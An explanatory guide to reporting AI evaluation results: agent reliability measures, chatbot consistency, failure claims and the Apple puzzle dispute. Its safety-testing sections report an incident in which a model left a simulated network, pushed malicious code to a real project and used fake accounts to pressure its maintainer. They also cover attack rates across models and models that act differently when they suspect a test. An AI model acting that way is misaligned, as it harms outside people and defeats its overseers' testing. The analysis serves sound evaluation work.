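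Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents tried 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench, five times each. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail, or changed the format of the data.

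They calculated 12 measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same outcome on every run, takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money. Robustness covers how well it maintains its accuracy when instructions or conditions change. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence accurately predicts its success, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

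Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results. With five runs per task, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so this measure means little without the agent's accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. The erratic model from the earlier example would score 0.64 over a very large number of runs but about 0.71 on average over five, because a few runs often agree by chance.

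Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off the main source of randomness wherever they could. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Most handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but some were sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was usually closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

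The main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Readers should know what the overall score contains before they repeat this finding. The score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, and outcomes make up only a third of consistency, or a ninth of the total. An agent that always succeeds but takes a different route each time would lose points, so the finding does not mean that agents fail as often as they did two years ago.

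The robustness score for rewording also needs explaining. It is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of each set gets a perfect score, even if it completes different tasks in each.

Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, predictability was better on the 26 for nearly every agent. An agent that is confident and right seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, since an agent can fail a faulty task in the same way every time.

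Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but they note that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic models do. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and recommend choosing the measures that matter for each use.

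They describe their framework as a starting point, based on two benchmarks with one set of surrounding software for each, and want people to use it alongside human oversight and monitoring. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on an earlier version of the study with 14 models, advises evaluators against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability or assuming that a more accurate model is more reliable. It also advises them to state whether a claim is about a system whose work a person checks or one that acts alone.

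### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Under this definition, two answers can use different words, examples and sources and still be consistent.

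The project's first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks. Staff assessed models' repeated answers to 22 questions for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. The overall picture was "mixed". Models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Models were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

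The title describes a chatbot getting a question wrong one day and right the next, which would happen even if nothing about the chatbot changed. If it has an independent 90% chance of answering correctly each day, this will happen on about 9% of consecutive days (0.1 × 0.9), or about six times in 70 days. To show that a chatbot's behaviour has changed, an evaluator could ask the question many times on each of several days and check whether the share of correct answers shifts by more than chance would explain. Even then, the cause could be a new model, new search results or new instructions from the company.

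Daily repetition also doesn't make up for a small number of questions. Asking 22 questions on 70 days produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but they are still evidence about only 22 questions. They can show that a chatbot's answer about voter ID is unstable, which matters if voters rely on it, but not how often chatbots are inconsistent on civic questions in general. The trade publication Disrupts headlined its article "AI chatbots fail civic fact tests", which leaves out the many questions that the chatbots answered well.

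### Stating unreliability without implying uselessness

A good sentence about inconsistency gives the single-try accuracy, describes what varied, and lets readers work out what the inconsistency means for their own use. These examples use invented results for M.

| Too broad | Better |
| --- | --- |
| M can't give a straight answer on tax. | M was right on 90% of tries, and on all five tries for 59% of questions. A majority vote over the five tries was right on 97%. |
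| M is easily confused by wording. | M's answer changed on 14 of 100 questions when we reworded them, and on 6 when we repeated them unchanged. |
| M's forecasts are meaningless. | In 11 of 100 pairs, M's probabilities for an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by more than 20 points. At least one figure in each of those pairs is off by more than 10 points. We don't yet know how accurate the other forecasts are. |
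| M is getting worse. | M gave an outdated tax threshold on 9 of 70 days. The errors were spread over the whole period, so we have no evidence of a trend. |

Sometimes a report should conclude that a model is too unreliable for a particular use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A person can correct an assistant's draft before using it, but an autonomous system may send a wrong payment before anyone checks it. Long tasks make this worse. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and no step can be corrected, the job will succeed only about 35% of the time.

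Inconsistency can also be harmful in itself. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice. Even if every customer checked the decision carefully, people in identical circumstances would still get different treatment. A high average score doesn't make this acceptable, because the airline has to apply one policy to everyone.

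The evaluator should determine what error rate is acceptable for the intended use and compare it with the error rate of the whole procedure, including any repeated tries and human review. If the measured rate is clearly too high and no practical safeguard lowers it enough, the report should advise against the use. If there were too few tests to tell, the report should say so. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, so a perfect score on 200 questions is not enough to support that claim.

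For M, a negative conclusion might read: "We advise against letting M send tax assessments without review. It made an error in 10% of test cases, above the office's limit of 0.1%, and we found no way to predict which assessments would be wrong. We did not find the same problem when M drafted assessments for an officer to check. After that review, 2 of 4,000 assessments (0.05%) contained an error."

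## Reporting that a model failed

The advice against letting M send tax assessments covers one system and one use. Many reports of failure reach much further, and Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, proposed a rule to prevent this. Anyone who describes how a machine learning model failed a test should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best models available for that kind of task
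3. whether the evaluator deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it

Bowman deliberately limits the rule to failures. Researchers are likely to repeat a success with each new generation of models, but they have less reason to repeat a failure. A reported failure can therefore become outdated without anyone noticing. Successes still need careful reporting, since a high score may depend on generous settings or on questions that the model saw in training.

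### Old failures in new papers

Bowman's first case is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. A simple program altered the test examples in ways that fooled many of the best systems but not people. Other researchers later tried the same attacks on newer models. The F1 scores below measure how much a system's answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

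| Test set | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First attack set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second attack set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

By 2019, the shortfall from a perfect score had roughly halved, from 61 points to 31 on the first attack set and from 50 to 23 on the second. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 paper as evidence about current systems. An award-winning 2020 paper used it to support the claim that the behavior of current deep learning systems is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans".

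The first attack lowered the score of ReasoNet, the older model, by 42 points and XLNet's by 20. A writer in 2020 could accurately have reported that the attack still worked, but about half as well as before.

Even new experiments often use old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analyzed pretrained language models, all from one 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. Anyone reviewing that literature would compare the successes of the latest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones.

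Some of this delay is justified, since careful analysis takes time and researchers often want to study an effect that others have already seen. But adding a newer model would often have been easy. DeBERTa, for example, works with nearly the same software as BERT. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

The lag between a model's release and the publication of its test results is still long. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) calculates the age of the models tested in 1,845 publications that compare language models. The median age at publication rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026, and 68.7% of the 2026 publications tested models at least a year old. Some of the increase was inevitable, because few such models were a year old in 2023. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios, in *AI is advancing too quickly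 for research to keep up* (2026), that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

Other researchers may not be able to check an old failure, because companies withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names fifteen models, and by August 2026 its authors could no longer query ten of them.

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter (2026) recommends testing several models and looking for problems they share, since a shared problem is less likely to be a quirk of one product. Such a finding is more useful, but it can still go out of date, because models released around the same time can share a weakness that the next generation lacks. The report therefore still needs to answer Bowman's second question.

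### Tests made from a model's mistakes

Researchers typically build an adversarial test set by asking people to write questions while a model answers them, then keeping the questions it gets wrong. As long as the model makes any mistakes, they can collect a set on which it scores zero. That score results from how they chose the questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong.

Suppose two models each answer 95% of ordinary questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. An evaluator collects 200 questions that the first model gets wrong. If the first model repeats its answers, it scores 0% on this set, while the second scores about 95%. A model closely related to the first would also do badly, even if it did well on ordinary questions.

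Bowman points out that a careful, well-qualified person could also score zero if an evaluator tested them only on questions where they had disagreed with the majority answer. Many language questions call for judgement, and anyone will sometimes disagree with the majority.

Researchers have nevertheless cited scores on such sets as evidence of general inability. For instance, Talmor and colleagues used results from one such set to claim that language models ignore negation.

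In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman argues that such test sets can't rank models fairly, because they disadvantage models similar to the one the question writers were trying to fool. Bowman still considers adversarial questions promising as training data and for studying a model's behavior. To measure ability, evaluators should decide which uses of language matter, hire careful people to collect representative examples, and check the examples thoroughly. The resulting test can be small.

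Some tests are only partly adversarial. In Humanity's First Exam, only the seed questions had to be ones a model got wrong, and the best models still got nearly all the questions right. Reports on such tests should answer Bowman's third question too.

### The harm that underclaiming does

A field that accepts false claims about its own failures will waste time on problems it no longer has, and may lose the trust of funders and reporters. Bowman is more worried about the people AI systems affect. If a company uses a biased system to screen job applications, researchers may be tempted to discourage this by stressing how little such systems understand. But the company can see that the system is useful to it, so it has reason to distrust those researchers, even when they correctly warn about bias.

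Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. Many of the largest effects Bowman expects, on education, medicine, law and surveillance, depend on the technology working well, and people have to start preparing before it does. Some researchers also fear that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Bowman argues that if they are right, the field should move effort into safety, and if they are wrong, someone should correct them before they misdirect money and regulation. Both responses require an accurate account of what systems can do.

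Bowman's prediction that critics who exaggerate will lose credibility with companies is plausible, but he offers no study of how companies respond to exaggerated criticism. A company that profits from a biased system might also ignore accurate warnings. Still, critics can show that a system ranks equally qualified women lower than men without making the exaggerated claim that it can't read a CV.

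### Hype, incentives and company claims

Bowman suggests that researchers often underclaim in response to hype. In an online discussion of an early draft, one reader agreed that the papers Bowman criticizes were misleading but doubted this explanation, because academics also play down earlier work in fields that have no hype. Researchers presenting a new method benefit if existing methods look bad. Several of the papers mention a weakness in language models and then propose a fix for it, which suggests they were not written to dampen excitement. Other researchers may have copied an old description.

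Another reader cited a paper introducing a model for ethical judgements. The paper compared the new model's 91% accuracy with GPT-3's 52%, but GPT-3 had received no worked examples. With a few examples and a better prompt, GPT-3 reached about 84%. Bowman replied that the incentives explanation sounded right and that the focus on hype was too charitable to some authors, though his published paper kept that focus.

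Incentives seem to explain these cases better. Neither explanation requires critics to seek out weaker models, and Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign of critics doing so. Reviewers can respond to the incentive by asking whether authors put as much effort into prompting the older model as into prompting their own.

Critics of the industry could also object that understatement by academics matters much less than exaggeration by companies. Bowman agrees that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the media, and warns that it can encourage reckless use of AI where mistakes do serious harm. Companies have more money to spread their claims and more to gain from them. According to ITPro, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all promoted reasoning models heavily to business customers. Researchers exaggerate too. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, a review of more than 2,000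 works from 2020 to 2024, found a rise in claims about models' reasoning abilities that didn't rely on human evaluation.

Overclaiming by companies may well be a larger problem than underclaiming, although these sources don't measure the two on a common scale. That wouldn't justify underclaiming, because someone who hears from a company that a model reasons like an expert, and from a critic that it can't reason at all, still doesn't know which tasks to trust it with.

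### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers started an argument over whether a failure came from the models or from the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

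The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. The models had no tools and had to write out every move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could produce up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. A program checked the moves, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

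On the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did no better than ordinary models from the same companies, and sometimes did worse. They did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both types fell to almost zero. Near that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be reaching "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

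Others went further. The headline of TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* applied the result to AI in general. In Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, Gary Marcus concluded that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, though he conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

#### Unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, replied that the failures mostly came from the design of the test. The clearest error was in River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen adds that the models got zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but gives no evidence that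 they recognised it.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases. In their revised paper, they write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which is vague, because the puzzle has no solution at that size. They also point out that their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

#### Output limits

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so an answer of 64,000 tokens has room for roughly 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which take 8,191. Models with that limit were therefore bound to fail with 13 or more disks, and the revised paper leaves those sizes out.

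However, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where a solution takes at most 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stopped early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Early stopping may explain some unfinished answers, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles typically came around move 40 or 50.

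Small errors can add up to a sharp drop to zero even if the models haven't suddenly lost an ability. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks almost never. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 failed at nearly the same size when they turned off random sampling, so random sampling wasn't the main cause. Small errors could still have added up, because a model can make mistakes without randomness. They have better evidence that the error rate itself varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

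Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable figures. The models could evidently express the method in code, but writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out the method for hundreds of moves without tools. The program matters more to someone who only needs the puzzle solved. Shojaee and colleagues had a good reason to exclude tools, because they wanted to study unaided reasoning, but their results don't show what the models could do with them.

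#### What survived

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. Over ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

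Their River Crossing results were very different from Apple's. When they used only solvable versions, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with very few solutions, so the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. The early failures Apple reported on this puzzle were a finding about the models it tested, not about reasoning models in general.

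The evidence still supports the finding that several reasoning models from the first half of 2025, working without tools, couldn't reliably carry out a long, well-known procedure by writing out each move. Whether they were "really" reasoning is a separate question, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science on it as "far from settled".

All the models in Apple's study are now well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of its four puzzles on the frontier models of late 2026. Readers therefore can't infer from the study at what puzzle size current models would fail. A rerun would be fairly easy, since a program can check the answers.

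By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved the 20-disk puzzle, which has far more than eight disks and takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used fairly small models without a reasoning mode. It asks for one move at a time, discards replies that show signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, and keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.

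If the votes are independent, each is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct move wins with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*), where *k* is the lead required to win. With *p* = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four would give about a 99% chance.

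This result is compatible with Apple's, because it came from a system, designed by people, that split the task into single moves and corrected errors along the way. It shows that one model's failure when working alone is poor evidence about what a system built from such models can do.

### Looking for the cause in the test

Evaluators should look for causes of failure in the test before they blame the model. The Apple dispute and some more recent studies suggest these checks:

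1. **Can anyone solve the item?** Evaluators should find a solution themselves or prove that one exists. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi because it has a solution at every size.
2. **Is there room for a correct answer?** If a full answer would be too long, the evaluator can ask for part of it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi prompt that asks for only the first 30 moves.
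3. **Did the evaluator receive a complete, readable answer?** *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) separates wrong answers from three other outcomes: an input too long for the model, a reply without the required answer, and a reply that the token limit cut short. Overlong output was the main reason for failure in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Time limits and software crashes need the same treatment.
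4. **Do the instructions match the scoring?** Lawsen notes that Apple's prompt for the block puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the scoring program accepted any valid solution. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.
5. **Does one slip spoil a long answer?** If so, the report should say where the first error usually comes. A model that goes wrong at move 40 of 255 has done better than one that goes wrong at move 2, but both score zero.
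6. **Did the evaluator keep raising the difficulty until the model failed?** Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, notes that people can make these puzzles harder until a model runs out of tokens. Every model will fail at some size, so the useful finding is the size, along with how people do under the same conditions.

Many of these checks need only the saved replies. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports an audit in which researchers checked seven of their own claims and assumptions and found strong support for only one. They found every problem without collecting new data.

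Evaluators should apply the same checks to a sample of the successes. If they look for faulty items only among the failures, every correction will raise the score. They should also be careful about excluding invalid replies. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, one model had to give a final answer when it ran out of reasoning tokens, and those answers counted. When other models exceeded their limits, the researchers excluded the replies, so accuracy on valid replies alone doesn't compare the models on equal terms.

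Reporting the score with unclear replies counted as wrong, and again with them left out, shows whether they matter. Three of M's 56 wrong answers on tax law were replies without a clear choice. M scored 72% with those replies counted as wrong and would score 73% with them left out, so unclear replies explain very little of its failure.

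## Reporting the results of safety tests

A safety test looks for harmful behaviour, such as a model helping someone plan an attack or an agent breaking into computers that its task doesn't involve. Evaluators often make the conditions more permissive than in ordinary use, because they want to find rare behaviour before it does damage. A harmful act in such a test therefore shows that the system can act that way under those conditions, but not how often it would in ordinary use. If the system does nothing harmful during a test, that doesn't show that it is safe.

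Batalis, a biochemist, compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments. If treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated cells, the treatment may have reduced the protein's production or sped up its breakdown, and measuring the amount can't show which. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may fail in an animal because it never reaches the tumour. Safety tests have both problems, since one result can have several causes and real use differs from the test.

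### A harmful act under test conditions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models' cybersecurity skills by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left the simulated network and attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer refused the code and AISI found no harm from the attempt.

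UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and its *Incident Report* counts 10 runs in which an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to Mythos 5. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11% to 35%. The interval applies only to further runs of this challenge under the same settings.

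Those settings were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

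The conditions can't be the whole explanation, because other models behaved very differently under similar conditions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October report on the incident, describes a test of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. All eight ran without cyber safeguards. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it held back.

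| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
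| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These results support the claim that Mythos 5 attacked more often than the other seven models in scenarios like these. They don't show how often it attacks anyone in ordinary use. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may have encouraged the models to try other approaches. Järviniemi and colleagues also offer no evidence about situations other than cybersecurity challenges.

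AISI also replayed the original incident in simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

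The first figure comes from replays that began with an attack already under way, and AISI counted preparing a harmful action as continuing the attack. "Mythos 5 attacks every time" would therefore be a bad summary. In the original runs, which began before any attack, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders about a fifth of the time.

AISI separately asked the models about the same situation. Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet attacked when it resumed the task, so an evaluator who had only asked questions would have missed the attacks. The mismatch between answers and actions also depended on the question's wording, so a report on such a mismatch should quote the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, but when AISI simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three.

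Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing a task biases its judgement of the evidence. They observed 15 kinds of invalid justification for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers commonly keep such files. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than the other models did, and these justifications always favoured continuing.

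The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they call their evidence indirect. The direction of the errors doesn't show whether they are right, because a model with a general habit of calling things simulated would make the same errors. A scenario in which believing things were simulated made the task harder could help separate the two explanations.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake accounts support that description of the model's actions, but its beliefs at the time are harder to establish. AISI said in August that it didn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

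### What a clean result rules out

Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. To work out what such a result rules out, suppose that each trial has the same independent probability *p* of a harmful act. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

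The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the limit is about 1%. The shortcut gives a slightly high limit when there are few trials.

Whether a 1% limit is reassuring depends on the harm and on how much people use the system. If an office gives M 10,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 harmful acts in that time. Three hundred trials without a harmful act can't exclude that rate, so "we found no harmful behaviour" should be reported with the number of trials.

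The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were three runs on each of 100 scenarios, and repeating a scenario may add little information. The limit is therefore between 3/300 (1%) and 3/100 (3%). An evaluator should report both the number of scenarios and the number of runs.

Evaluators can also miss harmful acts. If they notice only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*sn*), so 300 apparently clean trials with a 50% chance of detection are consistent with a rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth case. Anthropic then widened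 the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. In both searches, finding no further cases was evidence only about the transcripts covered and the incidents that the search could recognise.

A report should give the number of test runs that stopped early, because a model that did nothing wrong in an unfinished run might have done so later. In AISI's simulated challenges, Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs. Its 8% attack rate counts only attacks made before the runs stopped, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often in longer tests.

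The most serious problem arises when real use differs from the test. GPT-5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 500 simulated runs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6%, or 3% if only the 100 scenarios count. But its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked an easier target. When the original incident was replayed with the attack already under way, GPT-5.5 often continued it. The two tests counted different things, since preparation alone was enough to count in the replays. Even so, nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, and another 5,000 runs of the first test would have narrowed its limit without making it more relevant to the replays.

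The rule therefore limits the rate only under the conditions sampled. An evaluator could write:

> M took no harmful action in 300 runs, three on each of 100 simulated office tasks. We read every transcript. If the tasks are a random sample of the office's work, and we treat each task as one trial, M's rate of harmful action on such work is probably below 3%. We did not test M with access to customers' accounts, so the 3% limit does not apply to that case.

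### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. If it reasons that the people and computers around it are simulated, it may take harmful actions that it would avoid in real life, and the test will overstate the danger. It may also behave better than usual if it reasons that someone is testing its alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it. In that case, the test will understate the danger.

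Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both kinds of suspicion in the models' written reasoning during the 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less. As with Batalis's protein, the fall in attacks has two possible causes. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may be better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about which it was. In their report, Järviniemi and colleagues leave the question open and write that they can't confidently credit better alignment.

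More trials won't help if the model recognises those as tests too. Suppose M takes no harmful action in 300 runs but says it may be in a test in 270 of them. Only 30 runs remain as evidence of how it behaves without that suspicion, so the upper limit on its rate of harmful action rises from 1% (3/300) to 10% (3/30). Even 10% may be too low, because those 30 runs may have given M the least incentive to cause harm.

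Some of the 30 may also involve a suspicion that M never wrote down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, while its reasoning had raised the idea in 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. A report should give the rate of suspicion, explain how the evaluators measured it, and show results separately for runs with and without it.

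Harmful results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects that it is in a simulation. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. AISI therefore left Astra out of its main comparison of the incident replays, and it warns that Astra might act differently with access to the real internet. The 32% in the table still correctly records what Astra did in the simulation, and even there the attacks were outside the scope of its task.

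AISI advises evaluators to treat harmful acts as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the surroundings as simulated. Such acts show that the model will attack when it concludes that the target is simulated, and models can be wrong about that. Mythos 5 made this mistake in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found reasoning about simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use of its models. Good behaviour under suspicion counts for less because it shows how a model behaves when it thinks someone is checking, but not how it behaves otherwise.

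### Accepting a conclusion without the argument for it

Companies combine the results of many safety tests into a general judgement about risk, and a reviewer can accept the judgement while rejecting the argument for it. In one section of its August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report.

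Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this argument from separate claims, each with its own degree of confidence. One claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. This structure is useful because a reader can accept one claim and doubt another.

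METR did much the same in its October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

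How long a finding of low risk will last depends on the reasons for it. If the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to carry out a harmful plan, a more capable successor could make the finding out of date within months. If the risk is low because safeguards would stop such a plan, the finding might still hold for the next release, provided the safeguards still work. If a news item reports only that "outside reviewers agree the risk is low," readers can't tell which reason applies.

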